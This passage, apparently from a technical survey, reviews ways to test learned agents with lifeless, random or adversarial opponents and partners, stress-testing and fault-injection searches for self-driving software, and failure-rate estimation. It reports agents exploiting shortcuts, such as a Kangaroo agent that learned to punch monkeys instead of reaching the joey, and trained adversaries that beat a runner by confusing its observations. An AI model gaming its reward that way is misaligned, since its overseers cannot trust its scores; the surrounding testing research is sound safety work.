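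The opponent stays still only while the agent has to predict where the ball is going. This is a better test than a paddle that never moves, which would miss most balls and let an agent win points while playing badly.

The table shows the average scores over 30 games of six agents, each named after its learning algorithm. A score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it can range from −21 to 21.

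| Player | Normal opponent | Lazy Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random moves | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six agents beat the normal opponent but lose heavily to the lazy one. IMPALA rises from fifth place to first. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its learning method or its way of collecting data may explain this, but they did not test either idea.

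Two more agents used the same learning algorithm as the PPO agent but received images showing only the objects in the game. They scored 18 and 19 against the normal opponent and still scored 12 against the lazy one. An agent can therefore win this variant, and much of the PPO agent's collapse must be due to what it learned from raw pixels.

### When the opponent disappears from the input

Neuwirth and Riley found a similar weakness in an agent playing a version of Pong they built for an interactive exhibit (*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, 2021). The agent was trained against an opponent that always followed the ball, and it often reached 21 points. But it did no better than random actions against people, or against an opponent that followed the ball only as it approached and otherwise moved at random. The random movements misled the agent as a frozen paddle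 might, so the weakness does not depend on the opponent being still.

A new agent trained with a larger ball played well enough to compete with people. This fits the idea that the earlier agent relied on the paddle because the ball, at two pixels wide, was hard to see.

Neuwirth and Riley's agent received the difference between each picture and the previous one, which showed movement but made anything that stood still disappear. They got around this by removing the option to stay still from both players. An opponent that stops moving may become invisible to the agent, so a tester should check for such effects before interpreting a failure. The agents in HackAtari receive the last four pictures in full and do not have this problem.

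### Thirty-two altered games

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variants of 17 Atari games. Some variants only change colours, while others remove enemies or stop them moving. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and one variant stops all the cars. People's average score doubled in that variant, from 17.7 to 35.8. IMPALA's rose slightly, from 33 to 35, but PPO's fell from 31 to 8 and the other four agents scored zero or close to it.

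To compare games with different scoring systems, the researchers subtract the score of random play from every result:

change = [(variant score − random score on variant) − (normal score − random score on normal game)] / |normal score − random score on normal game|

For PPO in Pong, this gives (5.6 − 38.6) / 38.6, a fall of 85%. IMPALA's score falls by 10% on the same measure.

People also played 15 of the games, with one variant of each. IMPALA's score fell by more than 50% on 10 of the 15, and the other agents that learned from raw pixels did worse overall. Scores fell less for agents that worked from a list of objects and their properties. SCoBots, which chooses actions with decision trees based on such a list, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected the object-based agents, but most changes to how the games work cut their scores sharply.

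The researchers chose the 15 variants partly because most agents did badly on them, so these figures do not show how often agents fail on simplified games in general. Inactive enemies sometimes help agents score higher. In the shooting game StarGunner, one variant that was not part of the human study keeps the flying enemies still. DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 and IMPALA's from 167,000 to 878,000, while PPO's fell from 29,000 to 4,000.

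### The variant must be no harder for people

An agent's score can fall on an altered game because the game has become harder or because the agent relied on something the alteration removed. If people who have practised the normal game do just as well on the variant, extra difficulty is unlikely to explain the agent's failure. A tester should therefore count a failure as evidence of a shortcut only if people find the variant no harder.

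In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey while monkeys attack her. She earns points for reaching the joey, collecting fruit and punching monkeys. When the researchers removed the monkeys and their coconuts, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to zero. Plenty of points were still available, since people's average score rose from 460 to 2,431. PPO had apparently learned to fight monkeys rather than rescue the joey.

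People's scores rose on 13 of the 15 variants, usually by a lot. They fell slightly on BankHeist, where the variant adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also increases the reward for each robbery. They fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant changes the maze. Blüml and colleagues suspect that tiredness or overlearned routes explain the Ms. Pac-Man result, and still treat the variant as a simplification. Under the rule above, it should not count as one, even though the agents' scores fell further than people's did.

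The human comparison has other weaknesses. Everyone practised the normal game for 10 to 15 minutes and played it for another 15 before playing the variant, so practice could have raised the variant scores. Having half the participants start with the variant would have balanced this out. The groups were small, at about nine people per game. The main text gives 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, which leaves the 134 unexplained.

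In Pong, the human scores are weak evidence of whether the variant was harder. The participants were beginners who already lost the original game by 15 points on average, so their scores could not have dropped by more than about six points however hard the variant was. The two object-based agents that scored 12 are better evidence that the game had not become much harder. In tests of this kind, it helps to have a reference player who scores well enough on the original game for a large drop to be possible.

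A shortcut is not always a defect. If an agent will only ever play the standard Pong opponent, watching that opponent's paddle is a good strategy. The strategy becomes a problem when the agent has to face people, other programs or an opponent whose software has crashed.

### An agent can beat a lifeless opponent and still be easy to beat

An older set of experiments shows that passing a test can mean little. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested agents that controlled simulated robots in two-player contests. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out, and in Sumo a robot wins by staying upright after the other has fallen.

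The agents had trained through self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. Gleave and colleagues then matched them with an opponent that applied no force to its joints and another that moved at random. These two opponents won as many as 30% to 50% of games in Kick and Defend, but less than 1% in Sumo and You Shall Not Pass.

The rules of each game affect what these numbers mean. A goalkeeper wins whenever the ball does not go in, so a lifeless one gets credit for every shot the kicker would have missed anyway. In the humanoid version of Sumo, a robot that falls over loses at once, so a lifeless one has almost no chance however badly the other robot plays. You Shall Not Pass gives the clearest result, because the runner wins only by getting past the blocker, and it nearly always got past a lifeless one.

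The researchers then trained a new blocker specifically to beat this runner, using less than 3% of the runner's training time. The new blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The runner usually fell over without the blocker touching it.

To find out why, they used a form of input ablation, replacing the runner's readings of the blocker's position with fixed values from a typical start so that the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing. This "masked" runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but the masked runner won 99% of games against the trained adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by changing what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it.

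Unfamiliar input alone does not explain the runner's collapse. The researchers measured how much the activity in the agents' neural networks differed from their activity against a normal opponent. Random opponents produced activity almost as unusual as the adversary did, but the runner still beat them. Testers therefore cannot assume that the strangest-looking opponent is the most dangerous.

With further training, the runner learned to beat this particular adversary, which then won only about 10% of games. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. When the runner met each of them half the time, the normal blocker's share of wins still rose from just under half to 57%. But new adversaries trained against the improved runners won at least as often as the first one had. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up, so the extra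 training may have removed the original confusion but left another weakness.

Losing to an inactive opponent is therefore much more informative than winning, because a loss exposes a specific weakness with very little effort, while a win shows only that the agent can handle that opponent. Gleave points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) that people would struggle to find such worst cases by hand, because the adversaries do not look like difficult opponents. He recommends training an adversary against any agent whose failures could be dangerous, which took about eight hours on four processor cores for each agent. This is one form of the automated search for failures that the next section covers.

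The difference between these runners and the Pong agents may come from their training. The Pong agents had trained against only one opponent, which always followed the ball. The runners had trained against older versions of their opponents, and the earliest of those were probably clumsy or hardly moved. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same agent both kinds of training.

### Random moves as a minimum standard

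A random opponent also provides a minimum standard for agents not trained for the game. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), 44 language models each played 30 games of chess against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Most could not beat it consistently, and only one won every game. Only reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, scored above 50%.

A model can do badly against random moves because it fails to follow instructions, even if it plays reasonable chess. In the same tests, non-reasoning models made instruction-following errors about three times as often as reasoning models (71.9% against 24.4%). *ChessArena* (2025) similarly found that a few models did worse than a random player mainly because they failed to produce legal moves and forfeited the game. Testers should therefore record how each game ended, since a model that can't follow the move format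 needs a different fix from one that plays weak moves.

### Ten kinds of test for a cooking partner

Unlike an inactive opponent, an inactive partner leaves the agent without help. Testers can't fairly expect the usual score, so they need a pass criterion that describes what the agent should do instead.

Researchers often study cooperation using Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the usual research version, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both earn 20 points for each soup. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) wrote tests for agents playing this game, modelled on unit tests, the small checks that programmers write for individual pieces of software.

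They first listed unusual situations, such as a partner who has left the keyboard or a kitchen with too many objects on the counters. They turned each one into a specific starting position in which a person could easily tell what the agent should do, and set a time limit. If the right action was debatable, they dropped the situation. They made several versions of each test with slightly different positions, because details that shouldn't matter can change what a learned agent does. Finally, they watched trained agents play and played in unexpected ways themselves, which gave them ideas for more tests.

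The final set has ten kinds of test, and the table shows seven of them.

| Situation | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| A finished soup is standing on the counter | Pick it up and serve it |
| The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it on the counter |
| The partner is blocking the supply of an object the agent needs | Take one from the counter |
| Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put its own object down |
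| The agent is in the partner's way | Move aside |
| The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

In one version of the stationary-partner test, the agent has to collect and serve a soup that its partner would normally handle. The agent cannot tell from a single picture whether the partner has stopped playing or is about to move, so it has to remember that the partner has not moved for a while. Knott and colleagues therefore put this test and the random-partner test in a separate category for tests that require memory.

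Tests with an obstructive partner have to stop well short of the worst case, in which the partner could stand in front of the serving hatch for the whole game and no agent could score. For the same reason, a test with a stationary partner is fair only if one cook can finish a soup alone and the partner has not stopped in a narrow passage. The standard Forced Coordination kitchen is unsuitable for this test because it divides the cooks so that each needs the other.

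### Scores on the tests

Knott and colleagues trained agents in several ways, with five training runs for each, and tested them in four kitchens. They ran each test 50 times and used the share of successes as the score. No trained agent scored above 65%.

To check that the tests were reasonable, they also ran a hand-written planning program that lists the remaining tasks and picks one. Like the human participants in the HackAtari study, the program showed that a player without special training could pass.

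| Player | Unusual kitchen | Unusual partner | Unusual partner, memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning program, set to its highest ability | 86% | 95% | 75% |
| Programs trained to imitate people | 21% | 45% | 29% |

The planning program's 75% in the last column is surprising, because it stores almost nothing about earlier moves. It does the next useful job, whatever its partner is doing. An agent can therefore pass the stationary-partner test without detecting that the partner has stopped. A tester could check for this by running the same scene with a partner who is about to serve the soup and seeing whether the agent lets them do it.

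The researchers had first tried to measure robustness by pairing agents with real people, but people's behaviour varied so much that seeing a clear difference would have required a huge number of games. The scripted tests, by contrast, put the agent in the unusual situation every time.

### Why the tests and the average score disagreed

Knott and colleagues also measured each agent's average reward with 20 simulated partners that were not used in its training. Ten were programs trained to imitate people, and the other ten were versions of the planning program with more human habits, such as pausing to think.

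The two measures gave the most clearly different results for a training method called diverse starts. Normally, each training game starts from the same kind of position, and once an agent has found a good routine, it has little reason to explore anything else. With diverse starts, each game begins at a random moment in a recorded game between two people. This raised scores in nearly all test categories, but average reward stayed about the same for agents trained with imitation programs and fell for those trained with planning programs.

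A likely reason is that agents spent part of their training on positions that rarely occur in an ordinary game. That practice helps in tests that start from such positions but adds almost nothing to average reward over ordinary games. Anyone who chose a training method by average reward alone would have rejected diverse starts or seen no benefit in them.

By contrast, training with a mixture of imitation and planning programs clearly raised average reward compared with training with imitation programs alone, but hardly changed test scores. The 20 partners used to measure reward were the same kind of mixture, which probably favoured agents that had trained with one. The whole gain in reward came from a single kitchen, where the cooks had to pass through a narrow corridor.

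The tests cover only situations that the researchers thought of, and they omit debatable cases, including some in which a real partner's behavior is hardest to interpret. Knott and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust.

### What newer work has added

Recent studies use partners that are only partly inactive. *PopGen* (2026) tests Overcooked agents with four scripted partners that each do only some of the work. One loads onions and starts the pot but never serves. Another waits at the pot until the soup is ready and then serves it. The second would be a useful control for a stationary-partner test, because it has a good reason to stand still and an agent that takes over its job may just get in its way.

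*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses partners that lack particular abilities, such as a kind that cannot pick up vegetables and another that cannot cut or deliver anything. These partners are more like a robot with a broken gripper than a person who has walked away, since they keep working at everything else.

Testers can also vary how unreliable a partner is. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) describes a test with six new partners that act at random 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time. The agent sees only its own square of the kitchen and what it is holding, so it can judge its partner only indirectly. A range like this can show how unreliable a partner must be before an agent starts to take over, although this one leaves out partners between 10% and 90%, which are the hardest to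 judge.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports what share of its normal reward an agent keeps as its partner becomes more erratic. As with sensor faults, this ratio can make an agent look robust when its normal reward was already low, so a tester also needs the actual scores.

Other researchers disable a member of a larger team. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one unit in a simulated battle stops acting and stays in place. In one example the disabled unit is the medic. The others pull back their weakest members while healthier ones hold the front, and the team still wins. These examples describe individual successful battles, so they do not show how often the team copes.

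A teammate that disappears may be easier to handle than one that stands still. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) studies drone teams that lose members mid-task. The drones had trained in teams of different sizes, so losing one left a team size already covered in training, and they maintained their performance. A motionless teammate, however, remains in the scene, and the others may keep waiting for it, much as the robot arm kept acting on a frozen picture.

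The timing of a failure also matters. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) train teams with a program that learns which member to disable and when, so that failures happen at moments critical to the team's performance. Testers can time failures this way without using the training method, for example by stopping an Overcooked partner just after it picks up the only clean dish.

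Average reward is still the usual measure in Overcooked research. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), AI agents write the cooks' programs, and the main score is the reward earned with partners from independent runs. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) also compared average rewards in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, where they tested their agent in kitchens it had not trained in, with other trained agents, imitation programs and 73 people.

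Their agent did learn to adjust to weak partners. It had trained with partners saved at early, middle and late stages of their own training. In one position the researchers examined, it usually put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to add the onion to a fuller pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. That is a step towards taking over a partner's work, but even a poorly trained partner is not completely inactive.

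Adding a motionless partner to such an evaluation would take little work. Evaluators should report its result separately, because an average over many partners could hide a complete failure with the motionless one.

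## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

A fixed list of tests, such as the Overcooked tests, covers only the situations its writers thought of. A search program can try many more combinations of fault, timing and traffic. Training an adversary against a game-playing agent is one such search. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* lists three goals for these programs: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The first two give developers failures to fix. Judging whether an agent is safe enough to use requires the probability of failure, which a program designed to find failures usually doesn't estimate.

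### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. Researchers first used it on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the results contributed to the system's certification case. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their search works as follows:

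1. The tester defines failure, here a collision between the car and a pedestrian.
2. A second program, the solver, controls everything that would otherwise be random. At every time step it chooses how the pedestrian accelerates and how wrong the car's measurements of the pedestrian are. The driving program stays as it is.
3. The solver receives a score. A run without a collision costs 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. Each step also costs points, and unusual disturbances cost more than ordinary ones.
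4. Over many runs, the solver learns by trial and error to get a higher score.
5. The tester replays the solver's choices. Because they fix everything random in the simulation, the same crash happens again.

Many versions score each disturbance by the logarithm of its probability. The probabilities of successive steps multiply, so their logarithms add, and the crash with the highest total is the most probable one. If sensor errors follow a normal distribution, an error of *z* standard deviations scores −z²/2, apart from a constant. One error of three standard deviations and two perfect readings total −4.5, while three errors of one standard deviation total −1.5. If both sequences cause a crash, the second is about 20 times (e³) as likely.

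Koren and colleagues tried three starting arrangements. In one, the search exposed a real flaw in the driving program, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. In the other two, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, so the developers had nothing to fix.

A search can also return the same useless failure repeatedly. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used a search to find 25 failures in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian caused the failure, typically by walking up to a car that had already stopped. The researchers then added a reward for failures that differed from earlier ones. Pedestrians still caused 15 of the new set of 25, but in four the front car braked too little and in six the second car followed too closely. In a separate experiment, the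 researchers counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken formal rules of safe driving.

### A commercial truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies AST to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The planner chooses paths by rules and mathematical optimisation rather than learning, but the search needs no access to its code and would work the same way on a learned agent. In the simulated scene, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the solver adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

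They compared AST with ordinary random errors and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS trains a generative model to produce sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on those and repeats. The table shows results after 1,000 training runs for each search method.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
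|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The 94.6% measures how well the solver had learned to cause crashes, using extremely unlikely errors, not how often the truck would crash. The last two figures are on a logarithmic scale, so the crashes DiFS found were far more plausible, although differences in run length may account for part of the gap.

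The tester can partly control this through the penalty for ending without a crash. In trial runs, reducing the penalty from 10,000 to 1,000 lowered AST's collision rate from 96% to 72% but raised the average log-probability from −5,360 to −2,124. A tester who looked only at the number of crashes would choose the higher penalty, even though its crashes were less realistic.

AST's crashes also resembled each other. Warner and colleagues sorted them into three groups, and replaying each group's typical error pattern caused crashes again. DiFS found more varied failures. In four of its nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The other five were planner failures.

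The researchers assumed the truck's sensor errors rather than measuring them. They set the standard deviation along the road at 1 metre plus 2% of the distance, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres, and treated this as the worst that a sensor meeting its specification would do. That is reasonable for ordinary noise, but under this model the long run of similar errors from a frozen reading is practically impossible. The search can include a freeze only if the tester adds it to the available disturbances and gives it a probability.

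### FADE: searching the settings of known faults

*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents FADE, a fuzzer, or program that feeds a system many automatically altered inputs. FADE searches for dangerous versions of 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. The researchers tested it on Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu that combines camera and lidar data.

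FADE first drives each scene without a fault and discards the scene if Apollo already breaks a safety rule. It then creates four random versions of the fault, for example with different amounts of the lens covered. It scores each version on how much the fault shortens the time to a collision and how far it moves the car from its fault-free path. A genetic algorithm combines and slightly alters the best versions to produce new ones. The search stops when the best four stay the same for three generations.

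The researchers used 100 scenes for each fault and repeated the whole experiment ten times. They also recreated some of the failures with a real car, using cardboard boxes as the other road users.

| Fault | Average safety violations in 100 scenes | Share reproduced with the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Camera lens partly covered | 25.8 | 60% |
| Mud spots on the camera lens | 24.9 | 62% |
| Lidar turned out of position | 95.0 | 82% |
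| Lidar displaced | 90.6 | 80% |

Turning or displacing the camera, by contrast, caused fewer than one violation per 100 scenes. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo relies on lidar for distances and can use lidar data to correct a misaligned camera, but cannot use camera data to correct a misaligned lidar. They found fewer violations when they tried the same number of settings at random instead of using the genetic search.

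FADE counts a scene as a violation if the search finds more than five harmful versions of the fault, however rare those versions are in practice, so the 95 violations do not mean that a turned lidar causes a failure 95% of the time. It also counts a car that fails to reach its destination, so some of the violations could be safe stops. The tests with the real car covered only cases that had failed in simulation, so they do not show how many real failures the simulator would miss.

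FADE's list of faults includes neither a frozen picture nor a completely black one. The search finds dangerous settings of the listed faults, but a person has to come up with the list.

Dangerous fault settings can be hard to guess. In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos ran a genetic search over GPS faults in a simulated vehicle following another in a convoy. A position error of 1.1 metres was enough to cause a failure when it also grew by 0.1 metres per second. A tester who tried only a complete loss of GPS and a large sudden jump in position would have missed this failure.

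### DriveFI: predicting which faults are dangerous

Simulating every fault at every moment can take too long. Some of the researchers behind AVFI therefore built DriveFI, which predicts the dangerous cases first and simulates only those. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe tests of its prediction method on an earlier version of Apollo. Each fault changes one value inside the driving software for one camera frame, for example by setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting an obstacle. With 41 kinds of fault and 2,400 frames, a single driving scenario has

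41 × 2,400 = 98,400 possible faults.

At nine minutes per simulation, trying them all would take 615 days.

DriveFI first records a run without faults. At each frame it calculates the car's safety margin, the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. A Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the software's variables depend on each other, then predicts the car's motion after each possible fault. DriveFI selects a fault if the margin is positive without it and zero or negative with it. In one example, another vehicle changed lanes and reduced the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault that increased the throttle at that moment caused a crash.

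Across three scenarios, DriveFI selected 561 faults in under four hours. Simulating them took about another 54 hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused a collision, a gap of less than a metre or a lane departure. The dangerous faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames, such as those in which the software first detected a pedestrian or the car began to brake.

Jha and colleagues report a 3,690-fold speed-up, but this compares the 615 days of exhaustive search with only the four hours spent on selection. When the simulations are included, the speed-up is about 250-fold, or about 760-fold if the exhaustive search also covers all three scenarios.

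The DriveFI paper also reports that 5,000 random injections caused no hazard, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because many of those injections flipped single bits in the graphics processor, which rarely affected the controls. The three scenarios have 295,200 possible faults, of which at least 460, or one in 640, are dangerous. If all 5,000 injections had been drawn at random from that list, they should have hit about eight dangerous faults. Also, no one simulated all the faults that DriveFI rejected, so the number of dangerous ones it missed is unknown.

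### From failures found to a failure rate

Finding 460 dangerous faults says little about how often a car will fail, because each might occur once a day or once in the lifetime of a fleet. The overall probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ P(fault) × P(failure given fault)

The sum has one entry for each fault, one for each combination of faults and one for "no fault", so every trip counts exactly once. This example uses invented numbers to show how much three faults contribute.

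| Fault | Trips with the fault, per million | Share of those trips that fail | Failures per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera goes black | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Camera freezes | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Dirt on the lens | 10,000 | 0.05% | 5 |
| Total | | | 19 |

The share of trips that fail comes from fault injection, and running more tests makes it more precise. If the 60% came from 100 runs, the true value is probably between 50% and 69%, which changes the total by about two failures per million trips. The frequency of each fault has to come from field records or suppliers' reliability data. It is usually the less certain number, and more simulator testing can't improve it. If freezes were ten times as common as assumed, the total would rise from 19 to 127 failures per million trips.

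Public data are little help in estimating how often faults occur. Possenti and colleagues point out that datasets on difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather and contain few hardware, calibration or software faults. A tester who has to guess a fault's frequency should report the total failure rate for a low and a high guess as well as for the best one. The share of trips that fail when a fault occurs can be useful even if nobody knows the fault's frequency.

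The injected faults must also start at realistic moments. Starting them only at the worst moments a search found will make the failure rate far too high, while starting them at random may make it too low, because some faults are more common when driving is already difficult. For instance, low sun can overexpose the camera and dazzle other drivers at the same time.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose an agent passes every test with a given fault. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is about

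3/n

To show that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 episodes with the fault, the tester therefore needs about 30,000 faulty episodes without a single failure. If the fault occurs in one episode in 1,000, waiting for it to happen by itself would take

30,000 × 1,000 = 30 million episodes.

Injecting the degenerate input reduces the number of episodes needed from about 30 million to 30,000. At one minute per episode on one simulator, testing takes three weeks instead of 57 years. If the agent fails even once, the tester needs about 47,000 episodes to support the same claim.

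The calculation assumes independent tests. If the simulator and the agent always behave identically in the same scene, running each of 100 scenes 300 times gives 30,000 episodes but only 100 different tests. The upper limit is then 3%, 300 times what the tester wanted. Small random changes to each scene help, but 300 versions of one junction still have a lot in common. Runs from an adaptive search aren't independent either, since the search chooses each one based on earlier results.

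The result also applies only to the version of the agent that the tester used. After retraining, the count should start again from zero.

### Importance sampling

A tester can often reduce the number of runs by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. This is importance sampling, and *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) explains it with the standard formula:

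estimated P(failure) = (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of runs, and cᵢ is 1 if run *i* failed and 0 if it did not. The conditions of that run, xᵢ, have probability p(xᵢ) in real use and q(xᵢ) in the test. The weight wᵢ therefore reduces the influence of conditions that are more common in the test than in real use.

Suppose 1% of camera blackouts begin on a bend and 99% on a straight road. The tester runs each case 500 times, and the car fails 250 times on bends and never on straights.

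- Weight of a run on a bend: 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02
- Weight of a run on a straight: 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98
- Estimate: (250 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) / 1,000 = 0.005

The estimated failure rate is 0.5%, although a quarter of the test runs failed. In 1,000 ordinary random runs, the tester would expect about ten bends and five failures, but could easily see two failures or nine by chance. If straights are safe, the weighted estimate will usually fall between 0.46% and 0.54%.

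The example also shows the method's weaknesses. A single failure on a straight would have raised the estimate from 0.5% to 0.7%, because each straight run represents so many real ones. If blackouts also happen in tunnels and the tester never includes one, no weight can correct for the omission. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that probabilities may be misleading when a tester speeds up the process that produces failures.

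Long sequences of disturbances make the weights harder to control, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per time step. Over 500 steps, a ratio of 1.02 at each step gives a weight of about 20,000, while a ratio of 0.98 gives about 0.00004, so a few runs can determine the whole estimate.

### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

To use importance sampling well, the tester needs to know roughly which conditions are dangerous, and this is hard to find out when the agent almost never fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) proposed learning this from earlier versions of the same agent, which had failed much more often during training.

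They tested the idea on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and on a car in a racing simulator. For each task, they trained a neural network on records from the agent's training to predict failure from the starting conditions, such as the humanoid's pose or the shape of the track. To find a failure of the finished agent, they drew thousands of random starting conditions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. For each task, the table gives the median, across five agents, of the number of episodes needed to find one failure.

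| Task | Random starting conditions | Guided by the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |

The humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, but random testing would have needed more than 300,000 for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. A tester running an ordinary number of episodes would probably have concluded that the agent never fell.

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictions for importance sampling. They accepted each random starting condition with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, then weighted the results to correct for this. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence. The gain is much smaller than in the search for a single failure, because a good estimate has to cover all the ways the agent can fail.

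The search needs the predicted risks only to rank the conditions correctly, so the values themselves can be inaccurate. But the method depends on the finished agent failing in similar conditions to its predecessors. If training removes the old weaknesses and leaves a new one, the predictions can point the tester away from the new one. The researchers also used only starting conditions from the range the agents had trained on, so their results do not show whether the method works for a black or frozen picture.

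*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026), by researchers at MIT and NVIDIA, addresses failures in one system that do not carry over to another. Its method starts with many tests on a simulator or a related agent, where testing is easier, then uses a small number of tests on the real target to correct its predictions. It also favours realistic conditions and different kinds of failure. In driving, robot-arm and walking-robot tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. The gain is much smaller than in the humanoid study, but that study measured the time to find the first failure rather than the number of failures found.

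## Training on faulty inputs, or detecting the fault and stopping

When a test shows that an agent fails with a dead camera, its developers can include camera failures in the training data so that the agent learns to work without that camera. Or they can leave the agent unchanged and add a separate program that detects the fault and slows or stops the machine.

Training on faulty inputs makes most sense when stopping is dangerous or impossible. A walking robot that cuts its motors mid-stride falls over, and a drone that cuts them in flight drops. In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025) note that a failed sensor can cause a robot to fall, and propose training the control policy to withstand such failures. An agent trained this way can also respond to a fault without waiting for a detector.

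The argument for stopping is that once a car has lost its only forward view, it cannot detect a truck ahead, however much data it was trained on. A fault detector is also a fairly small program that engineers can test separately. And if an agent has learned to carry on despite a fault, people may not notice that something needs repair.

### How sensor dropout works

The usual way to train on missing sensors is sensor dropout, a name introduced by *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017). Each training step works as follows:

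1. Take a training example with data from all the sensors, and the correct output *y*.
2. Turn each sensor's data into features, the numbers that the rest of the network works with. Call the features from sensor *k* hₖ.
3. Draw a random mask, with mₖ = 0 for each sensor to remove and mₖ = 1 for each sensor to keep.
4. Multiply each sensor's features by its mask value, which sets the removed ones to zero.
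5. Compute the usual training loss ℓ and adjust the network *f* to reduce it:

loss = ℓ( f(m₁h₁, m₂h₂, …, m_K h_K), y )

The next example gets a new mask. Some versions blank the raw data instead of the features.

The correct output *y* stays the same whatever the mask removes, which can be a problem for driving. Suppose an expert braked for a truck that only the front camera could see. With that camera masked, the agent can't tell that the truck is there, so it learns something like the expert's average action across all situations that look the same to the remaining sensors. On an open road, that action is usually to keep driving. Developers who want the car to stop when it loses its forward view therefore have to change *y* for those examples as well as mask the camera.

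### MambaFusion: what a retained score means

In *MambaFusion*, Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026) trained an object detector that combines cameras and lidar, using a dropout probability of 0.15. They then tested it on nuScenes recordings with either all the cameras or the lidar missing. The table gives the share of each score that the detector kept and the score this implies.

| Input | Overall detection score | Mean average precision |
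|---|---|---|
| Cameras and lidar | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| No cameras | 68.5 (87.9%) | 63.8 (85.2%) |
| No lidar | 62.1 (79.7%) | 50.4 (67.3%) |

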